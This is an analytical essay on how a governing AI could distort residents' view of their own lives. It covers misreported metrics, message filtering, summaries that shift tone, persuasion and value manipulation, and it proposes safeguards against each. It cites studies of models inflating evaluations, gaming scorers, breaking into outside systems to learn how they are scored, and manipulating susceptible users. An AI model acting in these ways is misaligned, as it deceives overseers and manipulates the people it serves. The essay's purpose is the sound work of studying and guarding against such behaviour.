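These results describe where optimisation ends up, and Neth stresses that they don't show when it gets there. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy turns harmful, and they want a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The turning point in the table is obvious only because the numbers are invented. Maier, Maier and David also note that a powerful system changes the people it learns from, as a recommendation system changes its users' tastes, so the turning point may move.

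The remedies in these papers depend heavily on what people can see. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they watch the state of the world and regularly change the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the AI works slowly enough, wastes nothing and lets them intervene. In the table, effort spent on friendship does more good than effort spent on health once health passes 7.1. Residents would change the target at that point if they could see both columns, but if they see only the published one, they have no reason to. Neth considers a less demanding policy, stopping whenever life gets worse, but points out that it may be hard to tell whether life is getting worse, or why. Neither remedy helps much if the governing AI supplies all the evidence on that question.

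### Rewarded for what evaluators see

An AI that can affect what its evaluators see can also raise its score by doing so. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They assumed that evaluators see only part of what happens and judge by what they believe happened, whereas earlier analyses had generally assumed that evaluators see everything. Under Lang and colleagues' assumption, the AI learns to behave in ways that look good given what the evaluators can observe.

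They proved that when such an AI falls short of the best possible behaviour, it shows at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, making its performance look better than it is, for instance by hiding error messages while installing software. The other is overjustification, giving up some real performance to make a good impression. A governing AI that learned from an auditing body's approval might stop asking questions whose answers make it look bad, or take nurses off the wards to write reports about their work. It could do this without wanting to deceive anyone, because training would have favoured whatever pleased the auditors.

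The theorem doesn't predict how often this will happen in practice, and it depends on assumptions about how evaluators form their beliefs. Later experiments gave the worry some empirical support. Neth cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models became flattering or deceptive because users liked it, and others in which models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding problems and obscured what they were doing.

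By 2026 this had become a practical problem for people who test AI. In June METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. In August METR reported on AI agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scorer worked.

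These two findings show that capable systems can pay attention to how they are scored, and that a decision about what counts as success can change a headline figure more than twentyfold. Neither shows that a governing AI would falsify its statistics, since these systems were working on scored tasks and a superintelligence might be trained quite differently. METR was able to publish both ends of the range because it knew about the cheating and made the scoring decision itself. If a governing AI kept the records and chose the scoring rule, residents might see only the higher number.

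## When the governing AI carries communication between communities

Even if nobody publishes a figure for friendship, a woman in a scheduled community can write to her sister in a community with free evenings and mention that no one has dropped by since spring. Her sister may then notice that people drop by her own house twice a week. A statistician would have had to think of asking about visits, but the sisters didn't, because people writing to each other bring up whatever is on their minds. They also give details that point to a cause, such as "Maria finishes at half past six now and I finish at four," which a score of 54 out of 100 doesn't include.

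Letters are poor evidence because people exaggerate and each writer describes only their own experience. But their errors differ from those in official figures, so they can prompt residents to ask for a figure that is missing. This works only if the letters arrive as people wrote them, and here the governing AI carries them. It translates between languages, summarises and ranks messages for people who get more than they can read, and runs the delivery network.

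### How a carrier can change the news

The crudest method is blocking, in which a message never arrives. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes three forms of it. The Great Firewall blocks entire foreign websites, keyword filters stop people from posting banned words, and human censors read published posts and remove some of them. Writers could evade the keyword filters with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", a word from an official slogan. Most censorship was therefore manual. A governing AI would presumably understand such puns.

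With selective delivery, the AI decides who sees a message and when, but withholds nothing permanently. It might put a letter about the new tram line at the top of the list and one about lonely evenings on the fortieth page. It can also soften a message in translation, turning "I never see my friends any more" into "I've been busy lately". A translator could defend that as the polite local phrasing.

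Flooding hides a message by adding others. Suppose a resident gets 30 messages a day, 3 of which mention loneliness, and has time to read 20 chosen at random. She misses all three on about 3 per cent of days. If the AI adds 270 cheerful messages about other things, she misses all three on about 81 per cent of days, even though every message arrives intact.

An honest AI can cause much the same harm by shortening letters to save people time. When it cuts a two-page letter to three lines, it drops whatever it considers least important, including any mention of the doorstep conversations it already left out of its survey.

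Current systems already change the tone of what they summarise without anyone intending it. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86 per cent of cases. About 6 per cent of the summaries leaned noticeably towards the opening of the text, so a summary of a letter could underplay bad news left until the end.

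The changes didn't consistently favour good news. In the interviews, the models turned negative texts neutral in 9 to 13 per cent of cases and neutral texts negative in 7 to 9 per cent, while in the reviews they mostly toned down praise. These were small or old models, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. Alessa and colleagues found that some simple remedies helped, such as summarising the beginning, middle and end separately. That would help a summary cover the end of a letter, but the AI would still choose what to keep from each part.

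### Ten contacts and one filter

Suppose a resident has ten contacts in scheduled communities, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling her about the lost evenings. If they speak to her directly and independently, the chance that none of them tells her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

Now suppose all ten write through the same AI, which has a 90 per cent chance of removing the subject from everything it carries. If it does, she hears nothing about it. If it doesn't, her chance of hearing nothing is about 3 per cent, as before. Her total chance of hearing nothing is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.028, or about 90 per cent. Making more friends barely helps, because the same decision affects all their letters.

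A filter that judged each message separately would be much easier to beat, even if it removed nine complaints out of ten. The table gives the chance of hearing nothing in each case.

| Contacts | Direct contact | Filter judges each message separately | Filter removes the whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 74% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 54% | 90.0% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 5% | 90.0% |

A group of clerks with different opinions and levels of attention would behave somewhat like the filter in the middle column, while a single AI applying one idea of what matters is closer to the one in the last column.

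A few direct contacts make a large difference. If the resident with ten filtered contacts also has one friend she can talk to in person, her chance of hearing nothing falls from 90 to 63 per cent, and with five such friends it falls to 15 per cent. The real benefit is somewhat smaller, because friends often live near each other and avoid the same subjects.

Even if one complaint reaches her, it may not be enough to make her suspect the schedule. She may suspect it if three of her ten contacts write to complain about their evenings, but if only Maria's letter gets through, she will probably think that Maria has had a bad year.

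### What Chinese censors removed

Chinese censors seem to have chosen which posts to remove by their subject. King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They analysed 127,283 posts on 85 topics they had chosen, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall, mostly within a day.

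The researchers then examined 87 sudden bursts of discussion. For each, they compared the share of posts on the topic that censors removed during the burst with the share removed at other times. When the burst concerned an event that might bring people together, such as a protest, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by 1 point for bursts about government policy and by 4 for those about other news. Harsh criticism of the state did not make censors more likely to remove a post.

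Censors also removed posts that expressed praise. On a local website, they removed messages supporting an environmental campaigner, although the central government supported him too. They also removed posts about a rumour that had sent crowds to the shops to buy salt, in the false belief that its iodine protects people from radiation.

Residents who see their complaints get through may therefore be wrong to conclude that the channel is open. A governing AI that hid its aims could deliver every private complaint about the exercise class and remove only the messages in which people discover a shared grievance or arrange to meet about it. This is an inference from one government's conduct in 2011, but it suggests a better test. People could send criticism of the AI and proposals to meet, then check whether both arrive.

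King and colleagues could copy posts before censors deleted them because the censors worked by hand, after publication. They acknowledge that they couldn't see posts blocked before publication or anything people were afraid to write. An AI that filters messages before delivery would leave no public copy, so senders would have to keep their own.

### When outside news gets through

Opening a channel doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018; final version 2019) recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and excluded 331 who already used software to bypass internet censorship. They gave a random two thirds of the rest free access to such software for 18 months. Among students who got only the software, 53 per cent activated it, and fewer than 5 per cent of those active users regularly read foreign news.

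The researchers also encouraged some students to read blocked news sites for four months. Two months of newsletters about the sites changed little. The researchers then offered $2.50 for each correct answer in quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and these students' reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week. Most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, but don't rule out that they had formed a habit.

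The encouraged students learned about events that Chinese media didn't report, and became less satisfied with the government and more willing to act to change things. However, their average forecast for the Shanghai stock index was lower and less accurate than the other students'.

News also spread slowly between friends. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang estimate that this was far too little for the few students who already had access to inform the rest, but that giving every student both the software and the encouragement would have informed nearly everyone.

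East Germans watched West German television willingly, but they didn't respond to it as many Western observers expected. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared other districts with Dresden, where hills and distance kept the signal from most of the district. In a survey of 3,564 people, mostly young, in the winter of 1988–89, 64 per cent of those in Dresden never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. Dresden was otherwise similar to the other districts in housing, incomes, pollution and much else, so television could plausibly explain differences in political attitudes.

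Watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of their government, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. In the Dresden district, 6.03 people per thousand applied to leave the country in counties without reception, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. Kern and Hainmueller think the main reason was entertainment, since viewers were also more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. When residents of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials begged the state to leave it alone, reporting that everyone who had applied to leave the country had withdrawn their application.

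A state institute ran the survey and questioned only young people, although it tried to keep their answers anonymous. The figures on applications to leave make the result harder to dismiss. Kern later argued that West German television didn't help spur the 1989 protests either, as The Monkey Cage reported in *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

East German viewers could see that West Germans were richer, but on balance this didn't turn them against their own government. Students in Beijing did become more critical, after researchers paid them to look at particular news. Outside information probably leads people to object only if they pay attention to the parts that bear on how they are governed. If the same is true under a governing AI, residents could receive every letter and broadcast from a neighboring community and still rarely compare how they are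 governed with how their neighbors are.

Television had improved the East Germans' evenings, so their contentment also wasn't simply a mistake. If communities under a governing AI get different amounts of outside entertainment, that difference could affect their satisfaction as much as the schedule does.

### AI between the speakers

If the AI stopped carrying messages between communities, residents who share no language could no longer talk to each other, and nobody could follow what all twelve communities were saying. If each of the 600,000 residents wrote one 200-word message a week to another community, reading them all would take about 200 people working full time.

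AI can also help people understand each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", a language model that takes each person's written opinion on a political question, drafts a statement for the group, and revises it in response to their criticisms. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who only shared their opinions were not. The statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place.

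A mediator like this could still be poor at detecting harm. Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine for a different purpose, which was to maximise the group's approval of the statement. Suppose half of a group has lost friends because of the schedule and the other half has lost nothing. Everyone could approve a statement that residents value both convenience and time together, and readers in another community wouldn't learn that half the group was worse off. People comparing communities need to see the disagreements, so they would want the original opinions alongside any agreed statement.

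Summaries can also change opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four public issues. Some saw an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others saw none. Those who saw a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support.

People may not notice this. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and AI summaries of reviews. Both affected opinions, but participants said they preferred the reviews and often underestimated the effect of the summaries. Negative summaries influenced them more than positive ones, which is mildly encouraging, because a complaint may get attention if the summary includes it.

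People may find it harder to guard against light editing than against a summary they recognise as one. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers with expertise in machine learning couldn't reliably tell which research abstracts AI had written or edited, though they were confident they could. They rated human-written abstracts revised by AI as the clearest and most trustworthy, and rated those written entirely by AI lowest. The study didn't test private letters, but if the same holds for them, a resident might trust her sister's letter more after the AI had edited it.

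The AI can have all of these effects without arguing for anything. Their size varies by topic and reader. People can check a summary if the AI shows the original beside it, but few may do so, given how few Beijing students used their free access to read the news.

When the AI undervalues idle talk, even a perfect summary can do harm. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. If the AI summarises the sisters' letters so well that they stop writing long ones, they lose even more of that talk.

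### Ways round the filter

People who visit another community can see for themselves what life there is like. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) studies a 1972 policy that made it easier for West Germans to visit East Germany. It compares districts with different travel restrictions and concludes that the policy had a large effect on people's values. Visits may well work differently from television broadcasts, because a visitor can answer questions.

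Visits have their own biases. A woman whose sister comes to stay will probably ask for the week off, so her sister sees her with free evenings. People who choose to travel may also be more sociable or less content than those who stay at home. If the AI runs the trams and approves leave, it can influence who goes where without forbidding any trips. Residents need a way to travel that they can arrange themselves, even if it is slower.

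Human interpreters would let people who speak different languages talk without the AI. Interpreters make mistakes, but different interpreters make different ones, so their mistakes are less likely than the AI's to distort every message in the same way. Interpreters can also check the AI's translations. If the AI softens one letter in ten, interpreters who retranslate 30 letters chosen at random have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that it softened. People must choose the letters after the AI has delivered its translations, since otherwise it could translate those letters accurately and soften others.

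The same approach works for summaries. With the writers' permission, one person could read 1,000 randomly chosen letters in about two working days. If 300 of them mentioned lost evenings and the AI's summary of the week's letters didn't, the omission would be obvious. But communities would have to keep training interpreters even though free, nearly perfect translation makes the skill seem pointless, and few people may want to spend years learning it.

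Communities could also send delegates chosen by lot. If people draw the names in public, from a drum rather than the AI's computer, neither the AI nor the people most eager to travel decide who goes. If 30 per cent of households would mention the lost evenings, a delegate who talks privately with ten households has a 97 per cent chance of hearing about them. She must pick the households herself, and she shouldn't rely on the AI to interpret.

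Delegates also help with the lack of interest that Chen and Yang found, because a community can pay them to look. The weak spread of news between roommates suggests that delegates should report to a public meeting when they get home, since telling friends probably won't be enough. A delegate on a short visit will miss slow changes, though, and polite hosts may not complain to a stranger.

Residents could sign everyday messages digitally. The sender's device uses a secret key to produce a signature for each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character has changed, so a valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature covers only the original text, so a reader who needs a translation still has to trust the translator, but she can give a human interpreter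 a text she knows is genuine. If communities issue keys only to real people, signatures also make it harder to flood a community with messages from invented correspondents.

These guarantees depend on devices that the AI doesn't control. An AI that holds the signing keys can sign any message. It can also suggest gentler wording while someone is writing a letter, and the writer will then sign the gentler version herself.

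Signatures can't show whether any letters are missing. Someone who receives three genuine letters can't tell whether her sister sent three or nine. Numbering the letters helps, because if number 14 arrives after number 12, she knows to ask about 13. But she won't notice that the latest letter is missing until another one arrives, and numbering won't reveal a lost first letter from a stranger. If the sisters meet once a year, they can compare lists of what they sent, but they may discover the gap many months late.

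## When the governing AI shapes how residents judge their own lives

Suppose every letter arrives unaltered and a human interviewer from outside visits a woman in a scheduled community. He asks how satisfied she is with her friendships on a 100-point scale, and she says 75. Ten years ago she would have given the same social life a 60. Since then the AI has planned her days, taught her children and answered her questions about what is normal at her age. The interviewer records her answer accurately, but the AI had already influenced the judgement behind it.

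A more careful survey wouldn't help, because the distortion happens before the survey starts. If the schedule lowers residents' scores by 6 points and a changed outlook raises them by 4, the expected gap between scheduled and unscheduled communities is 2 points, the same as if the AI had added 4 points to the figures itself. The AI doesn't have to intend this, because an honest AI that considers doorstep conversations trivial will teach residents to see them that way too.

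### What may have changed

The woman's standard may have changed. She knows she sees her friends less and she minds, but nobody around her has free evenings either, so she now gives a 75 to a life she would once have given a 60.

Alternatively, her perception of her situation may have changed. Her calendar is full of names, and she believes she sees her friends about as often as ever because she has forgotten the visits that stopped.

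Or she may have changed her values. She knows exactly how few visits she gets, but she has come to care more about fitness and less about company.

If a resident has changed the standard by which she rates her life, her loss remains and only the rating has changed. If her perception has changed, she is making a factual mistake, which a diary could correct. If her values have changed, it isn't obvious that she has lost anything, and whether to take her contentment at face value depends on how she came to feel that way.

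### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists discussed adaptive preferences long before anyone applied the idea to AI. These are preferences or judgements that have adjusted to what a person's circumstances allow. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people have already adjusted those wants to what they can get. He distinguished the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing, from someone who deliberately learns to want what is possible, as the Stoics advised.

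The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Indian women who had put up with violence or bad water for years without thinking that anyone had wronged them. She concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. Her list of what matters includes being able to live with and care about other people, which the evening schedule makes harder.

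The main objection is that discounting people's own judgements is paternalistic. An outsider who tells a contented woman that she has merely adapted is claiming to understand her life better than she does. Uma Narayan argued in *Minds of Their Own* (2002) that women who accept restrictive customs often see the disadvantages clearly and are making the best bargain open to them. The theory is also hard to refute, since any contentment could be adaptation. A governing AI could also use it to dismiss the happiness of people in the free-evening communities, by saying they are happy only because they have got used to idleness.

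One reply is that people can doubt a judgement as evidence without overruling it as a choice. Residents who like full evenings can keep them, even if analysts don't take their contentment as proof that the schedule is harmless. Nussbaum allows for this by asking governments to secure opportunities, so that someone with enough food may still choose to fast. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), wants outsiders to treat a suspect preference as a reason to talk with the person, and to recognise that they may be wrong about her.

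Some adaptation is also sensible. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess doesn't need correcting. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) proposes to separate such cases from the fox's by asking whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

Residents could also try the alternative. If the AI offered everyone a year of free evenings without penalty and most people then went back to the full schedule, a lack of options would no longer explain their choice, but what the AI had taught them still might.

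### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Health is a useful test of self-reports because observers can compare what people say with how long they live. Sen (2002) made this comparison for the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar and the United States in *Health*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ. Kerala had India's highest literacy and longest lives, with a life expectancy of about 74 years, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had poor schools and clinics and low life expectancy, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. For the same diseases, Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Self-reports would therefore rank Bihar as the healthiest and the United States as the least healthy, the reverse of their order by life expectancy.

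Sen's explanation is that education and medical care help people recognise illness. Someone who has never heard that a condition is treatable may think it is a natural part of life. He sees some value in self-reports, since people know their own sensations better than a doctor does, but he thinks relying on them to judge a health system can be extremely misleading.

The comparison is rough because the life expectancies come from the mid-1990s, while the figures on reported illness come from the mid-1970s in India and the mid-1980s in the United States. But *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* finds that Kerala still had the highest reported rate in India in 1995, 2004, 2014 and 2018. In 2018 the rate was 294 per thousand people, compared with 79 nationally. Older populations have more illness, but Sen notes that the pattern also holds within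 age groups. A harder problem is that good medical care keeps sick people alive, so Kerala may really have more ill people at each age.

Tests on the same people avoid that problem. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what Indians said about their health with diagnostic tests and found that self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Living with an illness for a long time can have a similar effect to not knowing about it. *Does Self-Assessed Health Reflect the True Health State?* points out that people who have been ill for years may report much better health than people who have just developed the same illness.

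Researchers disagree about how far Sen's example generalises. *'In general, how do you feel today?'*, a review of self-rated health and ageing in India, describes the opposing view that people's perceptions are valuable in themselves because they influence whether people seek care. Within India, people with no education have also reported worse health than the most educated, which we would not expect from Sen's explanation. Self-reports may therefore reflect hardship within a population but still mislead when used to compare populations with very different knowledge of illness.

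People in Bihar thought they were well without anyone having to persuade them, because few people were in a position to tell them otherwise. This suggests that a governing AI that runs the clinics and schools could have the same effect by never treating loneliness as a complaint. Residents might then come to regard loneliness as part of growing older.

### Correcting for different standards

Survey researchers have a partial remedy called anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray and colleagues developed in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate them on the same scale as themselves. Everyone rates the same imaginary people, so differences in those ratings show how differently respondents use the scale.

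Suppose the interviewer describes three people. Clara hasn't had a visitor for a month, Ben has one a week, and Anna has one most evenings. Two residents then rate the friendships of all three, and their own, out of 100.

| Resident | Clara | Ben | Anna | Herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With free evenings | 20 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| With a full schedule | 50 | 80 | 95 | 70 |

Both give themselves 70, so an ordinary survey would find no difference. But the first resident rates herself between Ben and Anna, and the second rates herself between Clara and Ben. King and colleagues' simplest method replaces each person's score with her position relative to the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions, from 1 (below Clara) to 7 (above Anna), because a tie with a vignette counts as its own position. The first resident is at 5 and the second is at 3.

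King and colleagues tried this in 2002 with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. They asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked the same question about five people who all lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, whose neighbours were backing an opposition candidate likely to win, down to Moses, who couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered in silence.

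The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office and nothing similar had happened in China. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the ranking, because Chinese respondents had much lower standards for what counted as having a little say. About 40 per cent of them rated their own say below that of Moses. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and education, China was 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico before the correction and 0.36 below it afterwards.

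These samples didn't represent either country as a whole, and no independent measure of political say exists to confirm the corrected ranking. For eyesight, King and colleagues could check the correction against an eye chart. When they asked people in China and Slovakia how well they could recognise someone across a road, the raw answers were almost the same in both countries. The vignette-corrected answers indicated that eyesight was worse in China, and the eye chart results agreed.

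### What vignettes miss

The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, and that they all understand each vignette in the same way. The second assumption can fail. When the researchers considered using the ability to run 20 kilometres as a sign of good health, some people in sub-Saharan Africa told them that anyone who would even think of running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill.

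A governing AI could break the first assumption by flattering people. If it persuades a resident that she is unusually self-sufficient, she may rate Clara as lonely and herself as content even though both get the same number of visits. Her answers would then place her well above Clara, and the correction would make the mistake look more credible.

Vignettes also can't correct a changed perception. King and colleagues' statistical model assumes that people perceive their own situation correctly, apart from random error. A resident who believes she has a visitor every week will place herself next to Ben, even if a diary would show one a month. The Indians who didn't know they had hypertension would have misplaced themselves in the same way.

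Changed values are harder to deal with. If residents of scheduled communities have stopped caring about company, they will probably rate both Clara and themselves generously. The vignettes will still show that the residents have few visitors, but they won't show whether the residents have lowered their standards or no longer mind.

Vignettes that combine two goods might reveal more. Suppose Clara is fit but lonely, while Ben is unfit but has many friends. If people in scheduled communities rate Clara's life above Ben's and people elsewhere do the opposite, their values probably differ. King and colleagues treat such systematic reversals as a warning that the question measures more than one thing, which would make the correction invalid. The reversal would still be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't show whether the AI caused it or whether anything was wrong with it.

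### When changing people pays

An AI may have an incentive to change people's values. Alignment methods, which aim to make AI act according to people's preferences, generally treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows if the AI can alter them. In their model, the AI tries to maximise a total of the form

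Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

in which s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and t counts the steps. R is the reward, or how good a person judges each step to be. The new element is θ, the state of mind in which she judges it, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, the person's before the change or after it.

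Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom the AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his original state of mind, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once the AI has changed him, he rates each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up his judgements as he makes them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if their average long-run reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

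For the evening schedule, this suggests that an AI could accept years of complaints in order to get higher ratings later. Suppose a resident loses 6 points a year for three years, while lessons and messages persuade her that a full calendar is a sign of a good life. After that, she rates the same evenings 2 points a year above the free ones she used to have. The AI's total is down 18 points after three years, returns to zero after twelve, and is positive from then on.

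A recommendation system that looks only one step ahead can still influence people through clickbait, so shortening how far a system plans does not reliably prevent such influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and found problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing her can pay off |
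| The person's at the end | The AI may do anything to her that she ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds her to views she might have outgrown |
| That of the person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
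| The person's now, ignoring the future | The AI can still influence her and is less useful |
| One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Relying on the person's starting preferences can go badly, even though it looks like the safest option. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it. The last option in the table offers the most protection, but it depends on knowing what inaction would mean. That may be clear enough for a chatbot, but when someone has grown up under a governing AI, it is hard even to say what her life would have been without it.

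Carroll and colleagues offer these toy examples only to show that each answer can fail. They add that people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. Marcus Williams, Carroll and others later tested the concern in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an auditor who sampled a few conversations might see nothing wrong.

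### How persuasive current AI is

An AI's incentive to change people matters only if it can change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

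The human persuaders included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, averaged about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

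The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were only slightly more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

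In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI can also affect what people do, at least when little is at stake.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But a governing AI would talk to residents every day. If the 12.9 points faded at a steady rate over ten months, and a monthly conversation only restored the original shift, the effect would never drop below 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the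 effect.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may listen more to a friend than to a debater or an AI. Views on a policy may also be easier to change than someone's sense of whether she is lonely. But a governing AI would know its residents extremely well, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether this would help it persuade them. One experiment found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

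### Teaching and manipulation

A governing AI that never changed anyone's mind would teach badly and be even worse at medicine. Carroll and colleagues point out that people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots because they want to change. They also note that the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. The numbers in the example of Bob and his conspiracy theories could also describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

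Truthfulness alone doesn't separate teaching from manipulation, because the AI could tell residents a hundred true things about exercise and nothing about friendship. Residents also need a real chance to judge what they hear. Good teachers give pupils the time, the opposing arguments and the skills to disagree with their teacher. An AI that produces 37 claims in 14 minutes may leave people informed but unable to weigh any of them.

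Another criterion is whether people would endorse a change in their outlook if they knew how it came about. John Christman defended a version of it in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, and if nothing impaired her ability to reflect.

This criterion handles many cases well. A man who started walking because the AI explained that walking would help him sleep probably won't object when he learns why he changed. A woman who lost interest in her old friends because the AI kept putting their letters on the fortieth page will be furious when she finds out. The criterion also gives people a reason to demand records of what the AI showed them, since nobody can endorse a process they know nothing about.

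An AI can also produce residents' endorsement of the values it taught them. Suppose it teaches a girl from the age of five that busy people are happy. At thirty she finds out that the AI chose those lessons because it undervalues idle time with others, and she says she is glad it chose them. Her approval is sincere and fully informed, but she is judging the lessons by the values they gave her. Asking whether she endorses her own approval raises the same problem. Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

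Taken too far, this objection would discredit every upbringing, because parents also shape the values their children later use to judge them. But children usually meet other adults who disagree with their parents. If one AI runs all the schools in twelve communities, children there may not meet anyone who disagrees with it. The objection is therefore strongest where a single source has taught people both what to value and how to judge that source.

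People could give weight to the earlier self as well, and accept a change only if the person would have agreed to it beforehand. This would protect Bob but also rule out the piano lessons. They could also listen to people who have lived with both kinds of evening, as John Stuart Mill suggested for comparing pleasures, though those people may have had the same teacher. People from a reference community might be less affected.

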